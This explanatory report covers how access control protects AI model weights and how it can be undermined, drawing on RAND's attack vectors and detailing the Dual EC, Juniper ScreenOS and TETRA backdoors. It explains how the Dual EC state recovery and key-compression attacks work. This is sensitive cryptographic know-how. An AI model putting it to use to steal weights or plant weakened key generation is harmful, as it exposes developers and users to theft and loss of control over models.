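# Attacks on the access control that guards AI model weights: backdoors, weak encryption and leaked keys

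## What guards model weights, and four ways to undermine it

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They are stored in an ordinary computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate about 750 words once someone has the weights. The developer also loses control over how the model is used. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute the unconstrained version at scale.

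Developers therefore encrypt the weights and use software to control who can read them. In a 2024 report from RAND, an American research organisation, Nevo and colleagues call this software the access control system, a term they use loosely to cover encryption, authentication (checking who someone is) and permissions (what that person or program may do). A thief can get past such a system with one employee's stolen password. Rarer attacks target the system's own cryptography, its code, or the secrets that everyone's access depends on.

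### One request for the weights

Suppose a company stores a model as an encrypted two-terabyte file, and a server that answers customers' questions has just restarted and needs to load it. Details differ between companies, but common cloud services work roughly as follows.

A symmetric cipher such as AES protects the file, using one key to both encrypt and decrypt the data. This data key here is 32 bytes (256 bits) long, so there are 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need more than 10^57 years to try them all. The search takes that long only if every key was equally likely to be chosen. If a faulty random number generator could have produced only 2^32 different keys, the same machine would try them all in under a hundredth of a second.

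The data key can't be stored in readable form next to the file, so it is wrapped, meaning encrypted with a second key called the master key. The wrapped data key can safely be stored beside the file, while the master key stays in a key management service, which controls when master keys are released or used. The service often keeps the master key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key internally and does not release it. The module protects the master key from being copied, but it does not stop an attacker from using the key through a request that looks legitimate.

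When the server makes its request, it first proves its identity with a secret, much as an employee would with a password and perhaps a physical security key. An identity service checks the proof and issues a token, a signed statement that names the holder and expires after a set time. From then on, the server uses the token in place of the secret.

The server sends its token to the storage service and to the key management service. Each verifies the signature, which shows that the identity service issued the token, and then checks whether this identity may read the file or use the master key. If both checks pass, the storage service sends the encrypted file, the key management service unwraps the data key and returns it, and the server decrypts the weights in its own memory.

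### Signatures, certificates and attestation

The token's signature relies on public-key cryptography, which uses a pair of keys. The private key, or signing key, makes signatures, and the public key checks them. Anyone may have the public key, because computing the private key from it is infeasible.

Signing algorithms normally sign a document's hash rather than the document itself. A hash is a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes, that a hash function computes from a file of any size. With a sound hash function, finding two documents with the same hash, known as a collision, is infeasible. If an attacker can find a collision between a harmless document and a harmful one, a signature on the harmless document is also valid for the harmful one.

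A program that checks a signature must also know whose public key it is using. It learns this from a certificate, which ties the public key to a name and is signed by a certificate authority. Another authority may vouch for the first, and so on up to a root certificate that came with the operating system or browser. A certificate authority's signature proves only that someone with the authority's private key, normally the authority itself, made it.

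The weights are still exposed at the end of the request, when they must be unencrypted on the server so that the processor can calculate with them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces this exposure. It is a part of a processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator, so even an administrator with full control of the operating system should see only ciphertext.

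A key management service usually relies on attestation to check that the machine requesting a key is a TEE running approved software, and not a program pretending to be one. The processor hashes the software it loads and signs a report containing the hash with an attestation key, which the chip's manufacturer has certified. The service can then withhold the data key unless the report contains the expected hash. This check fails if the attestation key leaks, because anyone who has it can sign a report for a machine with no protection. Researchers have also read and altered the memory of TEEs directly. *AI Security Priorities* lists highly sensitive national security environments among the places where TEE-level security is insufficient.

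### Breaking the checks or going round them

Nevo and colleagues list 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. They found evidence that most had been used against real digital systems, though not necessarily ones that held an AI model. For a few, they relied on what experts told them. One category, "Undermining the Access Control System Itself", is easiest to understand by comparing it with two neighbouring categories.

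In "Compromising Existing Credentials", the attacker gets a legitimate user's password, key or cookie, for instance through a fraudulent email. The system works as designed and gives the attacker the same access as that user. Cancelling the credential ends access through it. In "Bypassing Primary Security System Altogether", the attacker finds a path that the security team wasn't thinking about, such as a forgotten training checkpoint or a badly guarded backup. RAND cites Microsoft, which exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 because an access token carried wider permissions than intended.

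An attacker who undermines the access control system makes its checks return the wrong answer. For example, an attacker with the identity service's signing key can forge a token for any user, including the one with the most rights. The log will show the token as valid, and resetting that user's password does not stop the attacker.

The line between stolen credentials and stolen keys isn't always clear. RAND's experts worried about people in engineering, legal or compliance roles who hold "break glass" access, an emergency right that may extend to all the relevant encryption keys. RAND classes the theft of such an account as credential theft, although the effect is close to that of stealing a master key.

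RAND also notes that this category tops the OWASP Top 10, a well-known ranking of software weaknesses, but cautions that the definitions may differ. That caveat matters because the ranking includes everyday permission mistakes on websites, so it is weak evidence of how often anyone forges a token at a company with a competent security team.

### The four vectors

*Encryption or authentication vulnerabilities* are flaws in the scheme that protects the data or establishes identity. WEP, the algorithm that once encrypted all Wi-Fi traffic, failed mainly because its underlying cipher had a weakness. RAND expects that only a few capable states can break foundational encryption, and there is some reason to think they would keep it secret. For example, differential cryptanalysis, which could undermine most ciphers of its day, became public in the late 1980s, although IBM had discovered it by 1974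 and the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew of it then.

An attacker doesn't have to break the foundation, though, because a weakness in any one component that generates keys, computes hashes or validates tokens is enough. RAND also includes taking over an authority that issues credentials in this category, and considers it the more common route. Such a capability is very expensive to acquire but cheap to use. RAND estimates that its owner could use it 10,000 times a year, limited mainly by the risk of detection.

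*Intentional backdoors* are flaws planted on purpose. Some can be used by anyone who finds them, others only by someone who holds a matching secret. RAND thinks they are extremely difficult to plant without influence over standards or widely used technology, which only a small number of states and a somewhat larger number of big technology companies have. It considers the task challenging even for them, and describes the NSA's success as mixed. Its clearest example is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned and whose devices they weakened. In the systems that handle a request for weights, a backdoor in the random number generator would let whoever planted it predict data keys, and one in the login software would let them in without any identity.

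*Code vulnerabilities* are programming errors in the software that controls access. Even when the cryptography is flawless, a faulty permission check can grant access that it should deny. RAND highlights privilege escalation, in which a user with few rights acquires more. It also warns that an attacker who can edit the software could record passwords as people log in, make supposedly random keys predictable, or turn off encryption without the user noticing. RAND cites a review by Lazar and colleagues of 269 vulnerabilities in cryptographic code reported between 2011 and 2014, though not all of them were in access control systems.

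*Access to secret material that undermines a protocol* means the theft of a secret that many parties rely on. RAND's examples include a certificate authority's private key and the keys that companies such as Intel or Cisco use to sign the low-level software in their hardware. The victim need not own the secret, so an AI company can lose its weights because a supplier lost a key. In the case of DVDs, the accidental exposure of a decryption key made the whole encryption scheme permanently useless.

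These vectors overlap. RAND lists one incident, the forgery of a Microsoft certificate that came to light in 2012, under both weak cryptography and secret material. For defending weights, what an attacker gains matters more than the category of the attack.

### Who could do it

Nevo and colleagues define five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind one operation. They then asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack vector is for each class. Each score covers a 20-percentage-point range in the chance of success, from up to 20 percent for a score of 1 to more than 80 percent for a score of 5.

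| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Encryption or authentication flaws | Intentional backdoors | Code vulnerabilities | Secret material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
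| OC4, standard state operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

These scores are low. Social engineering, the manipulation of employees, scores 3 for amateurs and 5 for crime syndicates. Less secure copies of sensitive data score 5 for both classes of state operation. Backdoors score only 2 for the best-resourced attackers, and only one other of the 38 vectors, a military takeover of the building, gets no higher. An attacker who could choose would usually start with employees and less secure copies.

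Each score describes a single operation against one arbitrary target, assumed to be an average technology company with only the most widely available defences. An attack counts as a success if it directly advances a theft, even if further steps remain, so the score is not the chance that someone steals a model. It also takes into account whether the target has the weakness and whether the attacker would be willing to take the risk.

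An attacker who tries repeatedly is more likely to succeed. If each attempt had a 30 percent chance and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds would be 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. The chance is lower if the attempts rely on the same flaw, because they then tend to succeed or fail together. But according to the report, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The method also scores one operation against one target, so it doesn't capture the effect of a backdoor in a widely used standard, where one success opens many targets.

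The team interviewed 32 people for these scores, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies, and most of them commented on only a minority of the vectors. The published figures are a rough "center of mass" of their opinions, not a calculated average. Opinions varied relatively little on digital attacks, including this category. Across all the vectors, however, experts agreed considerably more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The least certain scores are therefore in the bottom two rows of the table, where most of these attacks become plausible.

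The report's five security levels use the same scale, so a system at SL1 can probably withstand OC1 attackers, and so on up to SL5. As a rule, defences against a vector begin at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. Protection against intentional backdoors therefore begins at SL4, and protection against the other three vectors at SL3. RAND's suggested measures follow the path of the request quite closely. At SL1 the company encrypts weights on a best-effort basis, and at SL2 it keeps all keys in a key management system. SL3 adds approval by several people for sensitive access, and SL4 adds confidential computing, the general name for work inside TEEs. RAND offered all this as guidance, not as a standard, though documents from 2026 go further for SL3 and SL5. A later RAND report applies the five attacker classes to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, and lists 44 attack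 vectors for them.

### A large file and a small key

The file in the example is two trillion bytes, and its data key is 32 bytes. Copying the file over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, long enough for a monitoring system to detect the transfer. The key fits into a single network packet. Over a very slow hidden channel of 100 bits per second, the key would take less than three seconds to send and the file about 5,000 years. RAND considers the size of frontier models an advantage for defenders, and at SL4 it recommends hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave.

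An attacker who steals the key still needs the encrypted file, which is two terabytes. Companies may guard an encrypted copy less strictly than a readable one, on the reasonable view that it is useless without its key, so a backup or an intercepted transfer can be enough. The attacker can also get the file first. Someone who copied it last year can decrypt it with a data key that leaks today, even if the company has since re-encrypted its own copy. A stolen master key is worse, because it can decrypt every data key it protects.

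An attacker with a forged identity presents a token that passes every check, and the company's own services fetch the file, unwrap the data key and return weights that are ready to use. The attacker doesn't need to find the ciphertext or steal a key, but still has to move two terabytes out of the building, so limits on outgoing data remain useful after authentication has failed. Attestation may also help. If the key management service releases the data key only to an attested TEE, the attacker needs false proof about the machine as well as a forged token.

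Keys that decrypt the weights or authenticate someone to the system are also easier to steal through a side channel than the weights themselves, because they are much smaller. A side channel is a physical by-product of computing, such as power consumption or radio emission, that varies with the data. RAND reports that many experts think it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, because the file is too large and the channel too slow. But it cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 worth of equipment.

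Size is only part of the reason. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated correlation power analysis on both ciphers and neural networks. In this attack, the attacker records a device's power consumption while it processes many different inputs; each recording is called a trace. The attacker then guesses one small piece of the secret, predicts how the power should vary if the guess is right, and keeps the guess that best matches the traces. AES is easy to attack this way because the attacker can guess its key one byte at a time, so a 16-byte key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128.

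With no noise in the measurements, the simulated attack needed fewer than ten traces to recover the AES key. To make a copy about as accurate as the original, it needed 5,000 traces for an eight-layer image-recognition network and 20,000 for VGG-11, which has 11 layers. Even 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers. Recovering the exact weights can take more than 150,000 traces even for simple networks.

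Qaiss and colleagues attribute the gap to two properties of neural networks. First, a network discards information as it processes data, so the values in its deeper layers vary less and give an attacker less to compare. A cipher, by contrast, scrambles its data so thoroughly that different keys produce visibly different behaviour. Second, networks use floating-point numbers of limited precision, and rounding in long sums can make several candidate weights produce the same result.

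The set-up favoured the attacker. At realistic noise levels, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces, though the AES figure would presumably rise with noise too. The models were all small image models, so they are weak evidence about frontier language models. Still, the number of traces grew exponentially with depth, which suggests that deeper models would be harder to steal this way. For an attacker with a probe near the server, the key looks like a much better target than the weights.

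### Known thefts and leaks

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. RAND was referring to a language model from Meta that appeared online in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral that appeared in early 2024.

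Both statements can be true if leaks are counted separately from break-ins. Meta had given its model to outside researchers, and Mistral had given its model to early customers. In each case the leaked copy came from those recipients, so nobody had to defeat any encryption.

The lack of a confirmed theft offers little comfort, judging by RAND's interviews. Many of the national security experts interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public, and RAND notes that most intrusions by such groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A theft by forged token would be among the harder ones to detect, because the records would show an authorised request. The public evidence on how these attacks work therefore comes mostly from other targets, including radio standards, operating systems, email services and processors.

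## Backdoors in algorithms: Dual_EC_DRBG and the TETRA radio ciphers

A 256-bit data key protects a file only if nobody can predict the key's bits. A computer can't produce unpredictable bits by calculation alone, because a program with the same inputs always gives the same result. So it collects a small amount of physical randomness from its hardware and feeds this into a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that stretches it into as many random-looking bytes as other programs request.

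The generator holds a secret number called its state. At each request it computes an output from the state, then replaces the state with a new one. The formulas are public, so anyone who learns the state once can calculate every later output. Some outputs become public, so they must reveal nothing about the state. For instance, when two computers set up an encrypted connection, each sends the other a nonce, a random number that must not repeat but need not be secret. The same generator often produces the secret number used to derive the connection's key. An eavesdropper who could work out the state from the nonce could then calculate the key.

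Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC for short, is a generator with this weakness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in a standard in June 2006. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) traced how it got into the standard and explained how the attack works. Whoever chose the algorithm's constants could have done so in a way that gave them the secret number the attack requires.

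### The secret number behind P and Q

Arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, shows the principle. The generator has two public constants, P and Q. From a state s it outputs Q^s and moves to the state P^s. A designer who wants a backdoor picks Q = 5 and a secret number d = 3, then calculates P as Q^d. Since 5^3 is 125, which has remainder 10, P is 10. The designer publishes P and Q but keeps d secret.

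Suppose the state is now 4.

| Step | Inside the generator | Someone who knows d and sees only the first output |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 5^4 = 625, leaving 4 | Sees 4 |
| Next state | 10^4 = 10,000, leaving 18 | 4^3 = 64, leaving 18 |
| Second output | 5^18, leaving 6 | 5^18, leaving 6 |
| State after that | 10^18, leaving 9 | 10^18, leaving 9 |
| Third output | 5^9, leaving 11 | 5^9, leaving 11 |

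The first output equals the state only by coincidence. The holder of d raises the output to the power d. The order of the exponents doesn't matter, so (Q^s)^d = (Q^d)^s = P^s, which is the generator's next state. The holder then runs the generator from that state.

Someone without d would have to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 10, a problem called the discrete logarithm. With a modulus of 23, there are only 22 powers to try. Nobody knows a feasible method at the sizes used in real cryptography.

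Dual EC does the same with points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of coordinates (x, y) that satisfy a fixed equation. A rule for adding two points gives a third, and sQ means Q added to itself s times. On the usual curve, the coordinates and the state are 256-bit numbers. From a state s, the generator outputs the x-coordinate of sQ, and its next state is the x-coordinate of sP. If P = dQ, an attacker who sees the output solves the equation for y and so has the whole point sQ. Multiplying by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the x-coordinate of that is the next state. (The equation gives two values of y, but both lead to the same x-coordinate.)

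Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, pointed out that the mathematics of the curve guarantees that some number d links P and Q, but it is a backdoor only if someone knows it. A designer can rule that out by deriving the constants from a public text with a hash function, which prevents anyone from choosing d first and computing the constants from it. In its standard, NIST gave values for P and Q without saying where Q had come from.

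### What truncation costs the attacker

The real algorithm drops the top 16 bits of the 256-bit x-coordinate and outputs the remaining 30 bytes. An attacker must try all 2^16 = 65,536 values of the missing bits. About half of them match a point on the curve, which leaves roughly 2^15 = 32,768 candidate states. The attacker can then find the right one by comparing the output each candidate would produce next with a little more of the generator's actual output. Shumow and Ferguson tested this with a Q they had made themselves, and 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state in every experiment.

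Dropping more bits would have stopped the attack. Shumow and Ferguson suggested discarding half of the x-coordinate, which would leave an attacker 2^128 possibilities to try. NIST already had a separate reason to drop more bits, because in March 2006 the Norwegian mathematician Kristian Gjøsteen had sent it a paper showing that the outputs were measurably biased. Two cryptographers based in the Netherlands improved his result that May. Releasing far fewer bits was the obvious fix and, as Bernstein and colleagues note, would also have closed the backdoor, but the final standard still dropped only 16.

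Real connections often reveal fewer than 30 bytes in a row. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic, sends a nonce with 28 random bytes, so the attacker has to guess 32 bits instead of 16. To test the attack in practice, Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and seven other researchers put constants with a known d into four widely used cryptographic libraries, then used a 16-processor cluster to attack the connections each library made.

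| Library and situation | Guesses, at most | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|
| RSA Security's BSAFE for C | 2^16 | About 2 seconds |
| RSA Security's BSAFE for Java | 2^32 | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft's SChannel, several connections recorded | 2^32 | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft's SChannel, one connection recorded | 2^34 | About 3 hours |

The C version of BSAFE was so much weaker because it sent two random values one after the other, and together they contained a full 30-byte output. The fourth library, OpenSSL, had a bug that stopped Dual EC from working, so probably nobody had used it there. After the team fixed the bug, the attack took between about a second and 83 minutes, or longer if the attacker had to guess extra data that OpenSSL mixed into the state. With about 1,000 processors, most of these attacks would take under a minute. The attacker can also record a connection and decrypt it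 years later.

### From the first warnings to withdrawal

People inside the standards process had doubts well before publication. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He said Q could also have been generated openly, but the NSA had "kyboshed" this and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. In January 2005 two researchers at Certicom, a Canadian company, filed a provisional patent application that described the attack, ways to prevent it, and ways to use it to give "trusted law enforcement agents" access.

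NIST responded to the concerns by adding an appendix on how users could generate their own P and Q, but recommended against doing so. Products that needed federal certification had to use the supplied points anyway.

In August 2007, Shumow and Ferguson of Microsoft publicly warned of a possible backdoor in a short talk at the Crypto conference. Their slides state that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer knew the secret number. In November, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier brought the warning to a wider audience in the Schneier on Security post *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* NIST replied to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would, and kept the algorithm in the standard.

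Dual EC was still used after that, although cryptographers had assumed that nobody would choose it, since it was also thousands of times slower than its rivals. On 5 September 2013, three news organisations published reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The reports prompted people to recheck NIST's list of validated products, which showed Dual EC in dozens of commercial libraries. It was the default in RSA Security's BSAFE. NIST withdrew its recommendation that month, and RSA Security warned developers against using the default on 19 September, as Cryptography Engineering's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) recorded.

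### The evidence about the NSA

Kelsey has said publicly that the NSA provided Dual_EC_DRBG, and Johnson's email shows that the NSA blocked an openly generated Q. According to Kelsey, when the attack came up in an American standards committee in 2005, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to be certifiable.

The *New York Times* reported in 2013 that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered a fatal weakness in a 2006 NIST standard. The article didn't name Dual EC, but it described the weakness as one that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered in 2007, which fits only Dual EC. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the preferred or default generator in BSAFE.

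A March 2007 revision of the standard is harder to interpret. The 2006 version let programs mix additional input into the state before each request, which often disabled the backdoor by breaking the link between an output and the next state. The revision restored the backdoor by updating the state once more after each request. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state, although Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler way to do that. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) suggests that the NSA noticed that additional input disabled the backdoor and persuaded NIST to change the standard, but labels this a theory.

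Nobody has shown in public that the NSA kept d, or decrypted anything with it. The standard's real d has never surfaced.

Richard George, a former technical director in the NSA's defensive branch, gave a different account in May 2014. He said the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to want something so slow, and had no objection to others choosing their own points. He also said he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and recover the secrets in practice, and that no one had done it. The team that attacked the four libraries had posted a paper the month before showing that they had done it. George's account doesn't explain why products needed the NSA's points for certification, or why Johnson could not talk about a safer Q. As of 2015, Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on either question. Without d, the case remains circumstantial,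 but it is very hard to find an innocent reason for stopping Johnson from discussing a safer Q.

### Juniper: someone else's Q

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, sold NetScreen firewalls. Companies and parts of the US government used them to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted tunnels over the public internet. On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS, that could let an attacker decrypt VPN connections.

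Juniper gave few details, so outside researchers compared versions of the software. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, traced the decryption flaw to a change in the Q that ScreenOS used for Dual EC. Their updated account, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, is based on dozens of versions of the software.

As far as anyone knows, Juniper's own engineers introduced Dual EC in October 2008, in ScreenOS 6.2. They used their own Q instead of the NSA's. In what looked like a second safeguard, Dual EC would only supply starting values for another generator, X9.31. Programs would receive X9.31's output, so an attacker would never see raw Dual EC output.

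The safeguard never ran because of a mistake in how the program handled a loop counter. The loop was supposed to fill an area of memory with X9.31 output, but other parts of the program could change its counter. The routine that supplied fresh starting values set the counter to its final value, so the loop exited without producing any output. The same routine had left raw Dual EC output in that area of memory, and the firewall used those bytes instead. The mistake was so hard to spot that several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in the routine missed it.

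The same release lengthened the nonces in VPN connections from 20 to 32 bytes, enough to contain a complete output of Dual EC. This reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 2^96, for the 12 missing bytes, to 2^16. The release also began to generate nonces in advance, usually before the secret numbers for the same connection. Because an attacker can run the generator forwards but not backwards, this order often allowed them to decrypt a connection from its own traffic alone.

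In 2012 someone gained the ability to change Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. The only other change was to the expected result of a self-test, which would otherwise have failed. Access then passed from anyone who knew d for the old Q to whoever knew d for the new one. The researchers presume that the intruder knew the new d, since a random Q would have been useless. Nobody outside Juniper knows how the company generated the original Q, or whether anyone ever held its d.

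To test their explanation, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q whose d they knew, and recorded VPN connections in three configurations. They decrypted the connections in all three, using only each connection's own packets. But under the older version of the key-exchange protocol, some connections also depend on a shared password, and a strong password would have kept that traffic safe.

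In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper told customers that ScreenOS used its own points for Dual EC and passed the output through X9.31. The claim about X9.31 had been false since 2008, and the claim about the points had been false since 2012. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its generator without noticing that X9.31 never ran. When Juniper discovered the intrusion in 2015, its first repair restored the old Q. It agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

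### Can a backdoor serve only one holder?

The NSA calls a weakness that only it can use NOBUS ("nobody but us"). Dual EC looks like an ideal example. Without d, predicting the output is as hard as breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, so an agency that held d could read traffic without exposing it to criminals or rival states. Police forces have asked for something similar since at least 2014. They warn that encryption is making intercepted messages unreadable, and want companies to build in access that works only with a court order.

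*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* compares Q to the public half of an escrow key, which a trusted party holds to read other people's traffic. By replacing Q, the intruder in Juniper's case changed who that party was. The intruder therefore didn't need to steal the original key, which was the danger critics of such schemes used to concentrate on. Nobody could have detected the swap by testing the firewalls, because the output looked equally random with either point.

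Dual EC made it easier for an intruder to hide a change that silently exposed ScreenOS traffic to decryption. In a product without Dual EC, the intruder would have needed several far more conspicuous changes, which Juniper's engineers had already made to ScreenOS in 2008. An intruder who can edit source code can also plant a backdoor that doesn't depend on Dual EC. By April 2013 someone, perhaps a different intruder, had added a hard-coded password that gave administrator access to the firewalls, and it remained for more than two and a half years. But anyone who used the password had to log in to a firewall, whereas the holder of d only had to intercept traffic.

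A supporter of government access could also reply that the lesson applies only to constants in editable software. The Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993, built its escrow mechanism into hardware. That would make the mechanism harder to replace, but the manufacturer would still have to protect its designs, and the agency would still have to protect its key. Checkoway and colleagues argue that any new proposal should have to show that nobody could subvert it the way the intruder subverted ScreenOS. This seems fair, since neither the vendor nor a certified laboratory noticed anything for three years.

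Few organisations could have planted Dual EC in a standard, but taking it over in ScreenOS required access to only one company's source code.

### TEA1: a backdoor without a lock

The cipher TEA1 has a cruder backdoor than Dual EC, because anyone who knows how TEA1 works can break it, while exploiting Dual EC required knowing d. TEA1 is part of TETRA, a radio standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed in the 1990s. Police forces, armies, railways, pipelines and power grids use TETRA in more than 100 countries, according to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025). TEA1 is the TETRA cipher for general use. Emergency services in Europe use TEA2, and approved ones elsewhere use TEA3.

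ETSI kept the ciphers secret and showed them only to manufacturers and other approved parties who signed non-disclosure agreements. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, three researchers at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, extracted them from a Motorola radio by breaking into the protected part of its processor. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) shows that TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before using it. TEA2 and TEA3, which otherwise have a similar design, use all 80 bits. The researchers called TEA1's key compression an obviously deliberate weakening.

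An 80-bit key has 2^80 possible values, about 1.2 × 10^24, while a 32-bit key has 2^32, about 4.3 billion. Compressing the key from 80 bits to 32 divides the attacker's work by 2^48, about 280 trillion. A computer with a good graphics card can try all 4.3 billion values in about a minute. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take more than 500 million years.

ETSI (2023) responded on 24 July that export rules determine the strength of such encryption, and that it did not consider this a "backdoor". In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, said that a cipher with 80 bits of real strength would not have been exportable and that ETSI would have preferred a stronger one. Asked what he would call a backdoor, he suggested stopping a random number generator from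 being random, a description that fits Dual EC fairly well. Crypto Museum reports that, according to one of TEA1's developers, the reduction in strength was mandatory for export approval and clearly visible in the code.

Both sides therefore agree that someone weakened the cipher on purpose, so the word "backdoor" fits, although they disagree about using it. The more important disagreement is about who needed to know. Manufacturers knew the effective key length, and an ETSI spokeswoman said they could have advised customers on precautions. But customers saw an advertised 80-bit key, and Murgatroyd conceded that the algorithm's secrecy made it difficult for them to judge their risk.

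Murgatroyd also argued that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, since computing power doubles every 18 months. At that rate, computing power grew by a factor of about 100,000 over those 25 years, so a search that takes one minute today would have taken about 72 days on a single comparable machine. But a hundred machines would have finished in under a day, which suggests that 32 bits was enough to stop a hobbyist but not an intelligence service.

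The secret was also poorly kept. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006 that discussed exports of Italian TETRA equipment to Iran and described the encryption as "less than 40-bits". Murgatroyd knew of no attacks on TETRA, but an eavesdropper who only records radio traffic and decrypts it elsewhere leaves no trace.

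Midnight Blue's paper compares TETRA with two precedents, the exploitable mobile phone cipher A5/2 and the rigged cipher machines of Crypto AG. GEA-1, a cipher for early mobile data, resembles TEA1 more closely. It has a 64-bit key, but Christof Beierle and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker could break it in about 2^40 steps. As with TEA1, the weakness was apparently meant to satisfy export rules.

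### Later findings on TETRA

The researchers disclosed five weaknesses in 2023, and the most general one affects radios using any TETRA cipher, not just TEA1. TETRA radios take the current time from unencrypted broadcasts, and the time determines which stretch of random-looking bits encrypts each message. An attacker with a false base station can set a radio's clock back so that it uses the same stretch twice, then recover messages. This appears to be a mistake, not a backdoor. After the researchers privately reported their findings, ETSI released revised standards in October 2022 and added new ciphers.

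ETSI at first intended to keep the new ciphers secret as well. In November, ETSI (2023) announced that its committee had agreed unanimously to publish all the ciphers that protect TETRA's radio link. Critical Comms' *ETSI agrees to release TETRA algorithms to the public domain* reports that these included the replacements, TEA5 to TEA7.

For high security, Murgatroyd had recommended adding end-to-end encryption, a second layer that runs from one radio to the other. Midnight Blue next examined one such product, from a radio made by the British company Sepura. Midnight Blue's abstract for a talk at WHY2025, a Dutch hacker camp, describes an "intentionally weakened" variant that cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits. The underlying cipher, AES, is sound, but the shortened key weakens the encryption.

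The researchers also found that an attacker could insert speech into end-to-end encrypted calls. The Stack counted six new vulnerabilities, four of them critical. It isn't clear who uses the 56-bit variant or whether they know about it, according to press coverage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (2025). Schneier thinks the weaknesses look deliberate. ETSI's standard gives only design guidelines for end-to-end encryption, and several manufacturers sell their own incompatible versions, so publishing ETSI's ciphers does not open these products to scrutiny.

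The table compares key lengths at the speed of the attack on TEA1, which took one minute for 2^32 keys. Real speeds vary by cipher, and an attacker can use many machines at once.

| Bits | Where | Time to try every key on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | TEA1, effective | 1 minute |
| 40 | GEA-1, effective | About 4 hours |
| 56 | Sepura's weakened variant, effective | About 32 years |
| 80 | TEA1, advertised | About 535 million years |
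| 128 | Sepura's variant, nominal | About 1.5 × 10^23 years |

Of these effective key lengths, only 56 bits would take a single machine a long time to search, and 10,000 machines would finish in just over a day.

A deliberate weakness can be hard to distinguish from a design mistake. TEA3 contains a substitution table that maps two different inputs to the same output, which a careful designer would avoid. One cryptographer told Zero Day that it "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor". Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum, examined the table and called it poor work, but he and his team found no way to exploit it.

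### Data keys and the random numbers behind them

A company that encrypts its weights with 256-bit AES would be exposed to a Dual EC attack if its key management service used Dual EC to generate random numbers. In the most direct version, an attacker who knows d records a nonce from one of the service's connections, uses it to recover the generator's state, and calculates the data keys that the service creates afterwards. Longer data keys don't prevent this, because finding the state takes between 2^16 and about 2^34 guesses whether the keys have 128 bits or 256.

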